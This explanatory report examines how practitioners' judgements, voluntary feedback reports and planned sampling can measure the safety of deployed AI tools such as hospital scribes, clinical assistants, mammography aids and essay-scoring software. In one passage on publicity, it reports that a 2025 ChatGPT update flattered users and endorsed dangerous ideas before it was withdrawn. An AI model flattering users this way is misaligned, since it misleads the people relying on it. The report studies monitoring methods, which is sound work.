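Elhassan and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.61 between the models' preference ranking and their rate of harmlessness failures, but it is unclear what the minus sign means. If they used the rank numbers in their caption, where 1 is the most preferred, it would mean that popular models failed more often. If they used preference scores, where higher is better, it would mean that popular models failed less often. The scores and failure rates they publish for 12 models give a correlation of only −0.06, so the −0.61 is probably an error. In these data, a model's popularity is almost unrelated to how often it fails on harmlessness.

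Comparisons between models are unreliable because the models faced different cases, as Elhassan and colleagues acknowledge. Clinicians often gave harder material, such as heart tracings (ECGs), to models that can read images. On ECGs, 89.9% of all responses failed on harmlessness or accuracy, so a model could look dangerous only because it was tested on them.

Comparing two answers to the same question avoids this problem. For 5,168 comparisons, the researchers had the same clinician's preference and scores for both answers:

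| Quality | Preferred answer scored higher | Both scored the same | Preferred answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

Clinicians in the study by Elhassan and colleagues preferred the safer answer 93% of the time when the harmlessness scores differed, and the more accurate answer 97% of the time when the accuracy scores differed. These figures probably overstate the clinicians' reliability, since someone who likes an answer may score it higher on everything. Elhassan and colleagues stress that the preferred answer was no safer in 46% of comparisons and no more accurate in 39%, but most of these were ties, where clinicians had to choose on some other ground.

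Elhassan and colleagues then tested how well different features predicted clinicians' choices, using a measure on which 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect prediction. Harmlessness and accuracy together scored 0.55, while length, clarity and completeness scored 0.59. They conclude that surface features influence clinicians slightly more than safety does.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. All the features together scored only 0.73, far less than the sum of the two groups' scores, so the groups largely overlap and the small gap between them means little. Completeness is also more than a surface feature, because in NOHARM most of the severe risk came from things the AI left out. A clinician who prefers the fuller answer may therefore be choosing the safer one. Length is a more plausible source of bias. Preferred answers tended to be longer, but 50% of long answers failed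 on harmlessness, against 23% of short ones, perhaps partly because harder questions need longer answers.

The better argument against relying on preferences is that every comparison has a winner, even when both answers are dangerous. A clinician can sensibly prefer one wrong reading of an ECG to another, but a ranking built from such preferences doesn't show whether either model is fit to read ECGs. Researchers who collect preferences should therefore also ask whether each answer would be safe to use, and report the failure rates separately.

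### When experts follow wrong advice

In all these ratings, clinicians judge an answer after reading it. At work, the AI's answer can influence the judgement a clinician uses to check it. Researchers call the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily **automation bias**.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) measured this bias in ten people who read mammograms for the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers first examined 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later they examined the same cases with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas, while cameras tracked their eyes. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers the AI missed and 14 healthy cases it wrongly flagged.

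For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also made slightly fewer fixations per second on these images, 0.44 instead of 0.47. They seem to have taken the lack of an AI mark to mean there was no cancer.

Wrongly flagged cases had the opposite effect. Readers correctly cleared 39% of them with AI, up from 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* quotes the researchers as suggesting that readers may dismiss false alarms. If so, the readers were sceptical when the AI marked something but relied on it too much when it marked nothing. An audit of how often staff override a tool's alerts would miss errors caused by that over-reliance, because there is no alert to override.

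The experiment probably exaggerates how often this happens in practice. The AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far more than a hospital would tolerate, and the readers knew that no patient depended on their answers. All the readers worked without AI first, so the order could have affected the results. But a second look alone is unlikely to have cut detection by almost half.

An AI tool can mislead readers on some cancers and still help overall. If it misses 10% of cancers, and readers' sensitivity on those falls by 32 points, overall sensitivity falls by 3.2 points. A gain of about 3.6 points on the other 90% would offset this. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI, and the German screening study also found more cancers with it. In the test by Taib and colleagues, the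 AI missed 14 of 40 cancers, so the offsetting gain on the others would have had to be about 17 points.

An earlier experiment suggests that experience only partly protects practitioners from wrong AI suggestions. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced group classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly and the most experienced 82.3%. When it was wrong, the figures fell to 19.8% and 45.5%. As *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out, the AI was simulated, and the first ten suggestions were all correct so that the radiologists would trust it. The effect may therefore differ in size with a real product.

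Deference makes practitioners' agreement with an AI hard to interpret. A radiologist who misses a cancer because the AI didn't mark it will record that the AI was right, and the hospital will log the case as agreement between the two. The breast radiologist Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, warns that automation bias is "invisible from the inside", so asking radiologists whether the AI sways them won't reveal it. He advises them to form their own view before they open the AI's output and to note every disagreement. If the software stored that first view, a hospital could see how often the AI changed a radiologist's mind and, once the outcomes were known, whether those changes were correct.

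Practitioners can also trust a tool too little, as the Johns Hopkins clinicians did when they dismissed correct sepsis alerts.

### What practitioners judge well and badly

Practitioners are good judges of what they experience directly. Kaul and Khurshid accept that people should have the final say on qualities such as empathy and respect for social norms. People should also have the final say on how tiring a tool is to use. Practitioners can also be reliable on narrow questions of fact they can check. For example, the graders in Stanford's legal research study mostly agreed on whether answers were correct and properly sourced.

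Practitioners are much worse at judging anything that depends on a comparison they never see. A doctor who prescribes a drug learns how the patient fares with it, but not how they would have fared without it. Kaul and Khurshid argue that this limits how much clinicians can learn about treatments from their own cases. It also helps to explain the scribe and mammography results. No doctor writes the same note with and without a scribe, and a mammogram reader who has seen the AI's marks can't know what she would have found without them. A comparison group can provide the missing information in each case.

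Clinicians' opinions may also change when they leave the ward to write or grade a test. Kaul and Khurshid examined HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark for which clinicians wrote the grading criteria. About 86% of the criteria on clinical facts and decisions came directly from a guideline or a similar document, but in large studies of actual care, doctors followed guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time. Some of that gap is surely due to mistakes or outdated knowledge. But doctors sometimes depart from a guideline because they know something about the patient that its writers couldn't, and a clinician grading an invented case has no such knowledge. Practitioners therefore have most to add to a benchmark when they judge the AI's work on their own patients, pupils or clients.

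## How can voluntary reports become evidence?

Voluntary reports, such as a thumbs-down or a typed comment, come from people judging the AI on their own patients or cases, and they cost little to collect. But few users send them, and those who do aren't typical, so counting reports alone can't show how common a fault is.

### Who sends reports?

At UCSF, physicians can comment on any note that Abridge, an AI scribe, drafts for them. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyses the comments from 50,123 patient visits between June 2024 and October 2025. Physicians commented on 467 of these visits. All the comments came from 55 of the 470 physicians who used the scribe, and one physician sent 151 of them.

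Response rates were also low for an AI assistant at Stanford that answers questions about patients' records, according to *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026). *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a similar assistant at Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels. The best figures for older alerts that follow fixed rules come from *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022), which covers two US health systems, Mass General Brigham and Vanderbilt.

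| System | Uses | Reports | Reports per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCSF, AI scribe | 50,123 visits | 467 comments | 0.93% |
| Stanford, AI assistant | 74,729 interactions | 1,196 ratings | 1.6% |
| Saint-Luc, AI assistant (pilot) | 815 answers | 47 ratings | 5.8% |
| Saint-Luc, AI assistant (routine use) | 20,225 user messages | 190 ratings | 0.9% |
| Mass General Brigham, alerts | 21.3 million alerts | 2,033 comments through a feedback button | 0.01% |
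| Vanderbilt, alerts | 26.1 million alerts | 606 comments through a feedback button | 0.002% |

At Stanford, registered nurses rated the assistant's answers unusually often for how much they used it. Residents, who are doctors in specialist training, used it a lot but seldom rated it. Of the 878 ratings that Unell and colleagues analysed in detail, 189 came from registered nurses and only 21 from residents, so the ratings provide little evidence of what residents think.

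A pilot is a poor guide to how much feedback a hospital will get later. The Belgian pilot lasted a month and involved 28 physicians, who had volunteered and knew that researchers were watching. When the hospital then opened the assistant to all its physicians, nurses and students, the rating rate fell to about a sixth of its pilot level.

The design of the form also affects who responds and what they write. At Mass General Brigham, clinicians could click a smiling, neutral or frowning face, which opened a separate page for comments. They could also type a comment in the alert itself when they overrode it. They did this 393,444 times, nearly 200 times as often as they commented through the faces. But many override comments only explained a decision ("Patient discharging today"), so the comments left through the faces were more useful for finding faults.

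At Mass General Brigham, 59% of alert ratings were negative, compared with 80% at Vanderbilt. The difference doesn't show that Vanderbilt's alerts were worse, because Vanderbilt designed its system to keep a rating only if the user also wrote a comment, and people with a complaint are more willing to write one. In the Belgian pilot, 13 of the 18 written comments accompanied a negative rating, although positive ratings were slightly more common overall.

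### Why silence is not approval

A user who sends no report may be satisfied, but may also have missed the fault or been too busy to report it. Ignoring false reports, the number of reports depends on three things:

reports per use = share of outputs with a fault × chance that the user notices × chance that a user who notices sends a report

UCSF's physicians sent 390 comments that the researchers classed as related to safety, equal to about 0.8% of visits. These comments alone can't establish how often the scribe makes mistakes. The 0.8% figure would fit mistakes in 2% of notes if physicians notice 80% of them and report half of those, or mistakes in 32% of notes if physicians notice a quarter and report one in ten of those. The higher error rate is close to the 31.3% that Fox and colleagues found when they tested three other commercial scribes.

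Practitioners miss some faults. In the Kenyan records that Agweyu and colleagues studied, some of the AI's harmful recommendations appeared in the final notes. A clinician who has accepted a recommendation has no reason to complain about it.

Even practitioners who notice a fault may not report it. Dai and colleagues point out that a physician may correct an AI scribe's mistake without telling anyone. Griot and colleagues suggest that clinicians on busy wards rate an answer only if it is obviously wrong or extremely helpful, because rating takes time from patient care and explaining the rating takes extra clicks.

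Complaints can fall because users stop giving feedback, even if the answers are no better. At Saint-Luc, negative ratings dropped from 2.7% of answers in the pilot to about 0.5% of messages in routine use because users had mostly stopped rating. The share of ratings that were negative rose slightly, from 47% to 53%. Neither change shows whether the answers got better or worse.

An answer can get a thumbs-up and still contain errors. One Belgian physician rated an answer positively but complained that it had misreported which eye muscles a surgeon had operated on. Another chose "accurate information" as the reason for a positive rating, but commented that part of the advice didn't apply to the patient's drug. Both physicians may have found the answers useful overall, but a hospital that counted only the ratings would have missed the errors.

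### Faults that nobody had thought to test for

The strongest reason to collect reports is that users encounter situations test designers never imagined. During the Belgian pilot, a physician remarked that the assistant seemed to have access to imaging reports but not pathology reports. The hospital had not indexed its pathology results correctly, so the assistant couldn't find them. No benchmark of the language model would have revealed this, because the fault was in the hospital's data.

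In one of several examples from Rubins and colleagues, an alert warned anaesthetists that a patient due for heart bypass surgery had not received a beta blocker, a type of heart drug. A user overrode it, commenting that the patient "already received beta blocker". Staff checked the record and found that the patient had taken carvedilol, which was missing from the alert's list of beta blockers. After they added it, the alert fired 97% less often.

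Reports can also be fast. Staff at one site temporarily changed a drug-interaction alert to fire for every adult so they could take a screenshot, then accidentally released that version. Complaints arrived within minutes of the clinics opening. The team fixed the alert within four hours, by which time it had appeared in 2,042 patient encounters. The IT help desk passed on the same complaint much later.

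The UCSF comments describe faults in AI-written text, which are more varied. Dai and colleagues used software to group comments with similar meanings, discarded groups that had nothing to do with safety, and grouped the remaining 390 again:

| Subject of comments | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Drug names, doses or instructions | 72 | 18.5% |
| Details specific to sleep medicine | 67 | 17.2% |
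| Wording, patients' names and pronouns | 61 | 15.6% |
| Missing discussions, such as the risks of surgery | 59 | 15.1% |
| Statements attributed to the wrong person, and mistaken identities | 37 | 9.5% |
| Formatting and organisation | 34 | 8.7% |
| Other faults in the history, assessment or plan | 60 | 15.4% |

Some comments describe faults that a general accuracy test could easily miss. For example, the scribe gave too little detail on how to taper a drug, confused a patient's medical history with a caregiver's, and left out phone numbers that physicians had dictated for referrals. Other comments reported that the scribe recorded diagnoses the patient didn't have.

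The table can't show which mistakes the scribe makes most often, because physicians may check drug doses more carefully than family history, or consider a wrong dose more worth reporting. Some of the comments on wording and formatting that are labeled "safety-related" are also only loosely related to safety.

Someone still has to read the comments. On its first pass, the software left 148 comments ungrouped, some of which clearly described safety problems. A report of an unusual fault is especially likely to be left out, because there are no similar comments to group it with. GPT-4o summarised the grouped comments reasonably well, so a language model can save some of the work. But a hospital that reads only the summaries may miss the rare reports that make the exercise worthwhile.

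### Predicting which answers users will reject

Ratings can also show what different users want. Unell and colleagues treated a thumbs-down as a rejection and tried to predict rejections before the assistant answered. They trained a simple statistical model on earlier ratings and tested it on 19 weeks of later ones, retraining it each week with the new ratings.

| Information given to the model | AUC |
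|---|---|
| Wording of the question | 0.618 |
| User's role, department and the language model in use | 0.715 |
| All of the above | 0.719 |

Knowing who was asking and which language model would answer helped predict rejections far more than knowing the question did. Once the predictive model had that information, adding the question barely improved its predictions. GPT-4.1 did little better than guessing when the researchers asked it to predict rejections.

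Some of this probably reflects real differences in what people need. In cardiology, physicians rejected 9 of the 10 answers they rated, while nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40. One physician complained that a summary had left out the patient's pacemaker and earlier stents. Unell and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may find a general summary sufficient. But they may also have missed omissions that the physicians caught, and we can't tell which from the ratings.

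The model may also have learned the habits of a few individuals. The 878 ratings covered 129 departments, an average of about seven each, so one strict user could make a department look dissatisfied.

An AUC of 0.719 is of limited practical use here. At the strictest threshold in the study, the model flagged 25 questions and was right about 22 of them, but it missed 146 of the 168 rejections. That setting could help a hospital decide where to add a warning or offer a different tool. At the loosest threshold, the model caught all but one rejection by flagging 415 of the 427 questions, which is barely different from putting a warning on everything. The researchers could test the model only on answers that users had rated, so it may work less well on the 98% that users hadn't rated.

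### Aggregated individual reporting

Collecting comments amounts to monitoring only if someone combines them and acts on the results. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general design for this. People affected by an AI system report specific experiences, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain patterns lead to action. The design is modeled mainly on the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which collects reports of health problems after vaccination.

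| Part | Vaccines (VAERS) | AI scribe in a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| System under evaluation | Approved vaccines | The scribe |
| People who can report | Anyone who received the vaccine | Clinicians who use it |
| Administrator | US health agencies | The hospital |
| Content of a report | Vaccine, health problem, patient's characteristics | Comment, draft note, clinician's edits |
| Pattern that leads to action | A problem appears more often than expected | A clinically important error keeps recurring |
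| Action | Further research and public notice | Feedback to the vendor and advice to users |

A vendor that runs the reporting system knows when it changed the product and can fix problems, but it can also ignore or conceal what it finds. A hospital can't rewrite the product, but it can restrict its use and pressure the vendor. An outside body is more independent, but may have only the reports to work with.

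Dai and colleagues argue that individual reports rarely lead to wider change unless someone combines them. They contrast VAERS with the complaints database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which passes each complaint to the bank concerned. Banks have to respond, and academics have found worrying patterns in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from such patterns.

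The alert studies suggest that reports don't always need to be pooled. A single comment about carvedilol was enough to reveal a fault that affected many patients, because an alert with a faulty list makes the same mistake every time. A language model's mistakes are less regular, and one wrong dose in a scribe's note may be a one-off, so pooling reports matters more for generative AI than for simple rules.

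To pool reports, a team has to define what counts as a case, remove duplicates, find a denominator and choose a comparison group. It should also decide in advance what result would justify an investigation, and investigate if that result occurs.

### Defining a case and removing duplicates

A **case definition** states which reports count. For an AI scribe, it might be "the draft gives a drug, dose or schedule that differs from what the clinician said". Without a written definition, one reviewer may count misspelled drug names and another may not, so the total will depend on the reviewer.

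In the Brussels pilot, a physician reported a hallucination because the assistant wrote that the team was considering palliative care, which appeared nowhere in the record. The physician added that the statement was true. It counts as a hallucination only if the term covers any statement the record doesn't support, not just false ones.

Duplicate reports can come from several people describing the same event, which the team should count once. They can also come from one person reporting the same kind of fault many times, which is harder to handle because each report may be correct.

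The sleep-medicine comments at UCSF are probably an example of the second form. Dai and colleagues attribute the group largely to one specialist who sent a lot of feedback. They also found 22 comments praising the scribe for getting the "s" right in "restless legs syndrome", a concern few clinicians would share. So the size of the group is not evidence that the scribe does especially badly in sleep medicine.

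The researchers kept at most ten comments from each physician to reduce the influence of prolific reporters. This limit affected only five physicians but cut the total from 390 comments to 101, which implies that those five had written about 340 of the 390.

The sleep group shrank from 67 comments to 13. With a limit of ten per physician, at least two physicians must have contributed to it. Medication errors made up 21 of the 101 remaining comments, or 21%, compared with 18.5% before. That makes the medication finding more convincing, since it doesn't depend on the most prolific reporters.

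The researchers kept the ten comments closest to each physician's average, which discarded the most unusual ones. It would be better to count how many different people reported each problem and keep every comment for staff to read.

### A count without a denominator

The best-known collection of AI errors in law is a public database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started in 2025. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). That count can't measure how unreliable legal AI is, though people often cite it that way.

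Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database uses a fairly strict case definition. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which the court did not confirm the use of AI. It doesn't attempt to cover every fake citation, and a case never enters the database if neither the judge nor the other side checks the citation. A looser definition would give a different total. For example, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) combines suspected and confirmed cases.

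The total can't be turned into an error rate because nobody knows how many court filings people have prepared with AI. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". That is plausible given how many lawyers now use AI, but without a denominator it is only an impression. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most cases involve people representing themselves, so the total is also a poor guide to lawyers' work.

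Even trends are hard to interpret. The database grew from 149 cases to 690 between June and December 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Better detection could explain at least part of the rise. eDiscovery Today doubts this explanation because better detection should also have turned up many more cases from earlier years. But judges and opposing lawyers check the filings in front of them and rarely return to old ones, so better detection would mostly add new cases.

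More recently the numbers have fallen. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools. He may be right, but recent quarters are probably incomplete. The four figures total 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, 254 more than the database contained in mid-December 2025. At the rate of early 2026, only about 75 of those 254 would date from the last two weeks of the year. The rest must have entered the database late, and the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way.

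*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025. Unlike voluntary reports, the audit didn't depend on readers noticing and complaining, and it had a known total from which to calculate a rate. It also found that journals and preprint sites catch only a fraction of invented references, which is a reason to suspect that courts miss some too.

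Hospital software records every use of an AI tool, so hospitals have an advantage over courts in that they can always calculate reports per note or per alert. The result is still a reporting rate rather than an error rate.

### Comparing versions

A reporting rate means little without something to compare it with, such as an earlier version, another department or a rival product. Drug regulators often don't know how many people have taken a drug, so they compare the mix of reports instead. The **proportional reporting ratio** (PRR) is the share of reports on one product that concern a given problem, divided by the same share for other products:

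PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

For an AI scribe, *a* could be the number of reports about medication on the new version and *b* all other reports on it. The numbers *c* and *d* are the equivalents for the old version. Suppose that a hospital has these reports:

| | About medication | All reports | Share about medication |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| Old version | 40 | 400 | 10% |
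| New version, without 20 reports from one person | 10 | 80 | 12.5% |

The PRR is 30% / 10% = 3, so medication accounts for three times as large a share of reports as before. But if one person sent 20 of the 30 medication reports, removing them leaves 10 out of 80, and the PRR falls to 12.5% / 10% = 1.25. The 95% confidence interval changes from roughly 2.0–4.6 to 0.65–2.4, so the remaining difference could easily be due to chance. The first interval was misleadingly narrow because the calculation assumes independent reports.

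The team should apply the same rule to the old version, which may have had its own prolific reporter. Removing the 20 reports from the calculation only prevents one person's experience from being mistaken for everyone's. The team should still read them, because they may describe 20 real errors, perhaps in a specialty where only that person would notice them.

A high PRR doesn't necessarily mean that errors have become more common, even when every report comes from a different person. Suppose the old version wrote 40,000 notes and the new one 30,000. Medication reports then arrived at the same rate for both, one per 1,000 notes. The PRR is 3 only because other complaints fell from nine per 1,000 notes to 2.3, perhaps because the vendor fixed the formatting. Conversely, if an update doubles every kind of error, the mix of reports stays the same and the PRR is 1. A hospital that knows how many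 notes each version wrote should therefore calculate the reporting rates as well.

Ratings that include both approval and rejection allow a more direct comparison. At Stanford, users rejected 46.6% of the rated answers from GPT-4o mini and 25.5% of those from GPT-4.1 mini. The newer model may well be better, but the two models could also have had different users or received different kinds of questions. To rule that out, the hospital could assign questions to the models at random, or at least compare the models within the same department and month.

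### Setting a threshold and investigating

A team that looks through enough reports will almost certainly find something that seems unusual. If it checks 20 types of complaint, each with a 5% chance of a false signal, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false signal is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Repeating the checks every week raises that chance further. A team that picks its threshold after seeing the reports can also make almost any pattern look important.

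A common rule in drug safety is to investigate when there are at least three reports, the PRR is at least 2, and a statistical test suggests that the difference isn't chance. The scribe in the example would meet this rule before the 20 reports were removed but not afterwards. Dai and colleagues describe a sequential test, which lets a team check as reports arrive while limiting the overall chance of a false alarm. The test needs explicit assumptions about how much reporting habits vary between groups.

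Severe faults need a separate rule. One credible report that a scribe invented a drug allergy deserves immediate attention, whatever the ratio, because that error could kill someone. Waiting for a second and third report makes sense for complaints about clumsy wording.

Crossing a threshold produces a signal, and an investigation must then establish whether there is a problem. At Mass General Brigham and Vanderbilt, staff read the patient's record, test the alert's logic and, if necessary, contact the person who commented. For a scribe, they would compare the draft with the recording, then check a random sample of unreported notes for the same fault.

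Users' complaints can sometimes be addressed without making the model more accurate. When one of the two health systems introduced a set of sepsis alerts, users kept complaining that their patients didn't have sepsis. The team concluded that the main problem was that the alerts didn't explain why they had fired, and added the relevant risk factors, vital signs and test results. Rubins and colleagues say that clinicians seemed to consider this an improvement, though the alerts fired as often as before. If most of those alerts were false, the explanations made them easier to dismiss but didn't reduce their number.

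### How reporting systems fail in medicine

Medicine has relied on voluntary reports for decades, and their most basic weakness is under-reporting. Doctors report only a small minority of the side effects they see, and they are more likely to report severe or surprising ones. The unreported share also changes as a product becomes familiar, as it did at Saint-Luc within months, so a regulator can't trust the trend in reports either.

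Publicity can change the reporting rate much faster. In 2007, the makers of Eltroxin, a thyroid drug, changed the inactive ingredients in the tablets sold in New Zealand. The authorities had received a handful of reports about the drug in three decades, but more than a thousand arrived in about 18 months, amid heavy media coverage. Tests found the correct amount of the active ingredient in the new tablets. Some patients may have reacted to the change, but the coverage probably also led people to blame the tablets for symptoms they would otherwise have ignored.

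An AI update could easily cause a similar surge. If newspapers reported that a new scribe gets doses wrong, physicians would look for wrong doses and report more of them, and the PRR would rise even if the error rate hadn't. One check is to compare reports from before and after the story appeared. Another is to examine notes from the old version just as closely and see whether they contain the same errors.

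Publicity can also draw attention to a real fault. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users posted many examples on social media of it flattering them and endorsing dangerous ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues note that this fault was unusually well suited to popular posts because it affected many people and the examples were often funny. An AI scribe that mishandles drug-tapering instructions is unlikely to get the same attention. Dai and colleagues also warn of review bombing, in which people coordinate to flood a system with hostile reports.

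Combining reports can hide a problem that affects only some people. After COVID-19 vaccination began, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Later analysis of VAERS reports helped show that the higher risk was mainly in younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that breaking the reports down by age and sex from the start would have revealed this sooner. Analysts could similarly break down reports about an AI tool by specialty, by whether a visit involved an interpreter, or by whether a pupil is still learning English. However, each extra subgroup adds another chance of a false signal.

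Reports are also useless if nobody has time to read them. At Mass General Brigham, staff spend about an hour each working day on override comments and up to another half hour on cases that need closer review. Rubins and colleagues acknowledge that other hospitals may lack the resources to do this. They also found that a frowning face without a comment didn't help, because staff couldn't tell whether the user disliked the alert or the whole record system.

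A comment box can even create a new risk. Some clinicians typed their passwords into the override box by mistake. Others used it for messages about the patient, such as "implant is MRI compatible", apparently assuming that the staff running the scan would see them. But the comments went to the team maintaining the alerts, who didn't read them until the next day.

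## How can planned sampling use practitioners' judgement?

A hospital can find out how often its AI scribe makes mistakes by having clinicians check a planned sample of notes, whether or not anyone has complained. A few hundred notes are enough to roughly estimate the error rate across many thousands, as long as the hospital knows each note's chance of being selected.

### Weighting the sample

Suppose a scribe writes 10,000 notes in a month, and users or software flag 500 of them as possibly wrong. Reviewers read a random 100 of the flagged notes and a random 200 of the rest.

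| | Notes written | Notes read | Read notes with a serious error | Estimated total with a serious error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 100 | 40 (40%) | 200 |
| Not flagged | 9,500 | 200 | 4 (2%) | 190 |
| All | 10,000 | 300 | 44 | 390 |

The estimated error rate is 390 out of 10,000, or 3.9%. Using only the flagged notes would give 40%. Pooling all 300 notes without weights gives 44/300, or 14.7%, which is also far too high because a third of the pooled notes were flagged, compared with 5% of all the notes the scribe wrote. Weighting corrects for this by counting each flagged note that reviewers read as five notes and each unflagged one as 47.5.

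The true rate is plausibly between 2% and 6%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the unflagged notes, where the estimate is based on only four errors, so extra reviewing time should go there. A simple random sample of 300 notes would be almost as precise, but it would probably find only about 12 serious errors instead of 44, giving the hospital fewer examples to learn from.

The sample also provides a check on the flags, which in this example missed about half of the notes with serious errors. Flags can miss many errors in practice too. In the Penda study, Korom and colleagues found diagnostic errors in 46.2% of visits that AI Consult had marked red for diagnosis, but also in 20.5% of those it had marked green.

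*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used weighting to audit AI systems that made a series of decisions about each patient in stored records and written cases. An LLM judge rated every decision in 1,289 runs, and clinicians then reviewed a random 300 runs, with extra ones from the groups the judge had rated as unsafe. The judge rated 50.0% of decisions as potentially unsafe, while the weighted estimate from the clinicians' ratings was 23.5%.

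Even by the clinicians' standard, of the runs on one hospital's records that reached an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% included a decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. That figure depends heavily on who does the rating. When ten reviewers judged whether the potential harm from the same 50 errors was at least moderate, their agreement was only slightly better than chance (kappa 0.16).

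### Samples that leave out ordinary cases

A large sample may not give a reliable overall rate. New Zealand's exam authority, NZQA, uses software to mark a national writing test. *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review* (Dong and Darr, 2026) compared the software's scores with those of human markers on 32,406 answers and found an exact match 79.6% of the time. But NZQA had chosen answers that the software scored with low confidence, answers near the pass mark and some with especially high or low scores. The 79.6% is therefore not a reliable agreement rate for the whole test, and a few hundred randomly chosen answers would have given a better estimate. Dong and Darr suggest that NZQA consider adding a random sample.

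Texas already combines the two approaches. According to the Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study*, the quarter of answers that go to human markers includes a random selection as well as answers the software scored with low confidence. The state could analyse the random selection separately to estimate how often the software and human markers agree overall.

Massachusetts has people re-mark 10% of machine-scored essays in grades 3 to 8, according to Massachusetts DESE's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*. A percentage is an odd target, because precision depends on the number of essays re-marked. A random sample of 400 essays would give almost the same margin of error for a state with 40,000 essays as for one with 400,000.

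Lawyers have used planned samples for years to check software that sorts documents before a trial. In an **elusion test**, they read a random sample of the documents the search left out. Sidley, a law firm, describes a patent dispute over neck-worn cooling fans in which the two sides fought over missing emails and an order then required the plaintiff to run an elusion test.

ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* points out that an elusion test can mislead if lawyers sample only the discarded documents. Suppose software discards 90,000 of 100,000 documents, and a sample shows an elusion rate of 1%, meaning that about 900 of the discarded documents are relevant. At that rate, the software found about 90% of the relevant documents if 8,100 of the 10,000 it kept are relevant, but only about 40% if 600 are.

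Lawyers use the term **recall** for the share of relevant documents that a review finds. Estimating it requires sampling both the documents marked relevant and those marked irrelevant. In *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues cite a 2024 order in litigation against Uber that required the parties to disclose recall but set no minimum.

### When reviewers find no errors

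If 300 randomly chosen notes contain no serious errors, the true rate could still be about 1%, by the 3/n limit given earlier. A scribe with that rate would produce such a sample about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), and would make about 100 serious errors across 10,000 notes.

Smaller samples leave much more uncertainty about the error rate. In *Guideline-Concordant Answer Quality of Five Large Language Models on Indication Criteria*, the ChatGPT models each gave 26 answers about hip replacement and made no major errors. Even if those questions had been a random sample of what doctors ask, a model's true rate of major errors could have been as high as 11%.

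### How reviewers should read the cases

Reviewers should not know whether anyone flagged a note, or how an LLM judge or another reviewer rated it. They also need the recording or transcript to spot omissions. At least some cases should go to two reviewers who work separately, and the hospital should keep both original verdicts. If the reviewers talk first, the junior one may defer to the senior one, and their verdicts may match even when their own judgements differed.

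Reviewers should normally come from the specialty that handles the case. A hospital could test how much this matters with little extra work by also sending a random tenth of its cases to a non-specialist.

Mixing in decoys can show whether reviewers are too quick to confirm an error. When Fox and colleagues audited three scribes, a physician confirmed 20 of the 21 errors that their AI reviewers had verified, but also confirmed all nine decoys, which were suspected errors that the AI reviewers had rejected. The AI reviewers followed a very strict standard, so the physician may have been right about all nine. Passages known to be correct would make better decoys, because a reviewer who called them wrong would clearly be mistaken.

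The form should ask about safety and preference separately, because different methods suit them. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers assessed AI answers to 30 legal tasks. The researchers had produced the answers at three intended levels of quality. The ranking closely matched the intended one when the lawyers chose between two answers (an average correlation of 0.91), but barely matched it when they scored answers against a list of criteria (0.15). Comparisons therefore work well for choosing between two tools, but each answer still needs its own safety rating.

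Chen, Jiang and colleagues scored safety separately from correctness because an unnecessary test may be poor medicine but harmless, and a defensible treatment can still carry real risk.

Only some disagreements between reviewers have a right answer. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, a perspective by Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (November 2026), contrasts two examples. A note either includes the instruction to seek emergency care or it doesn't, so if reviewers disagree, one of them has made a mistake and a third person should settle it. But reviewers can reasonably disagree about whether a note is complete enough, and a hospital that forces a single verdict loses information about what its doctors want.

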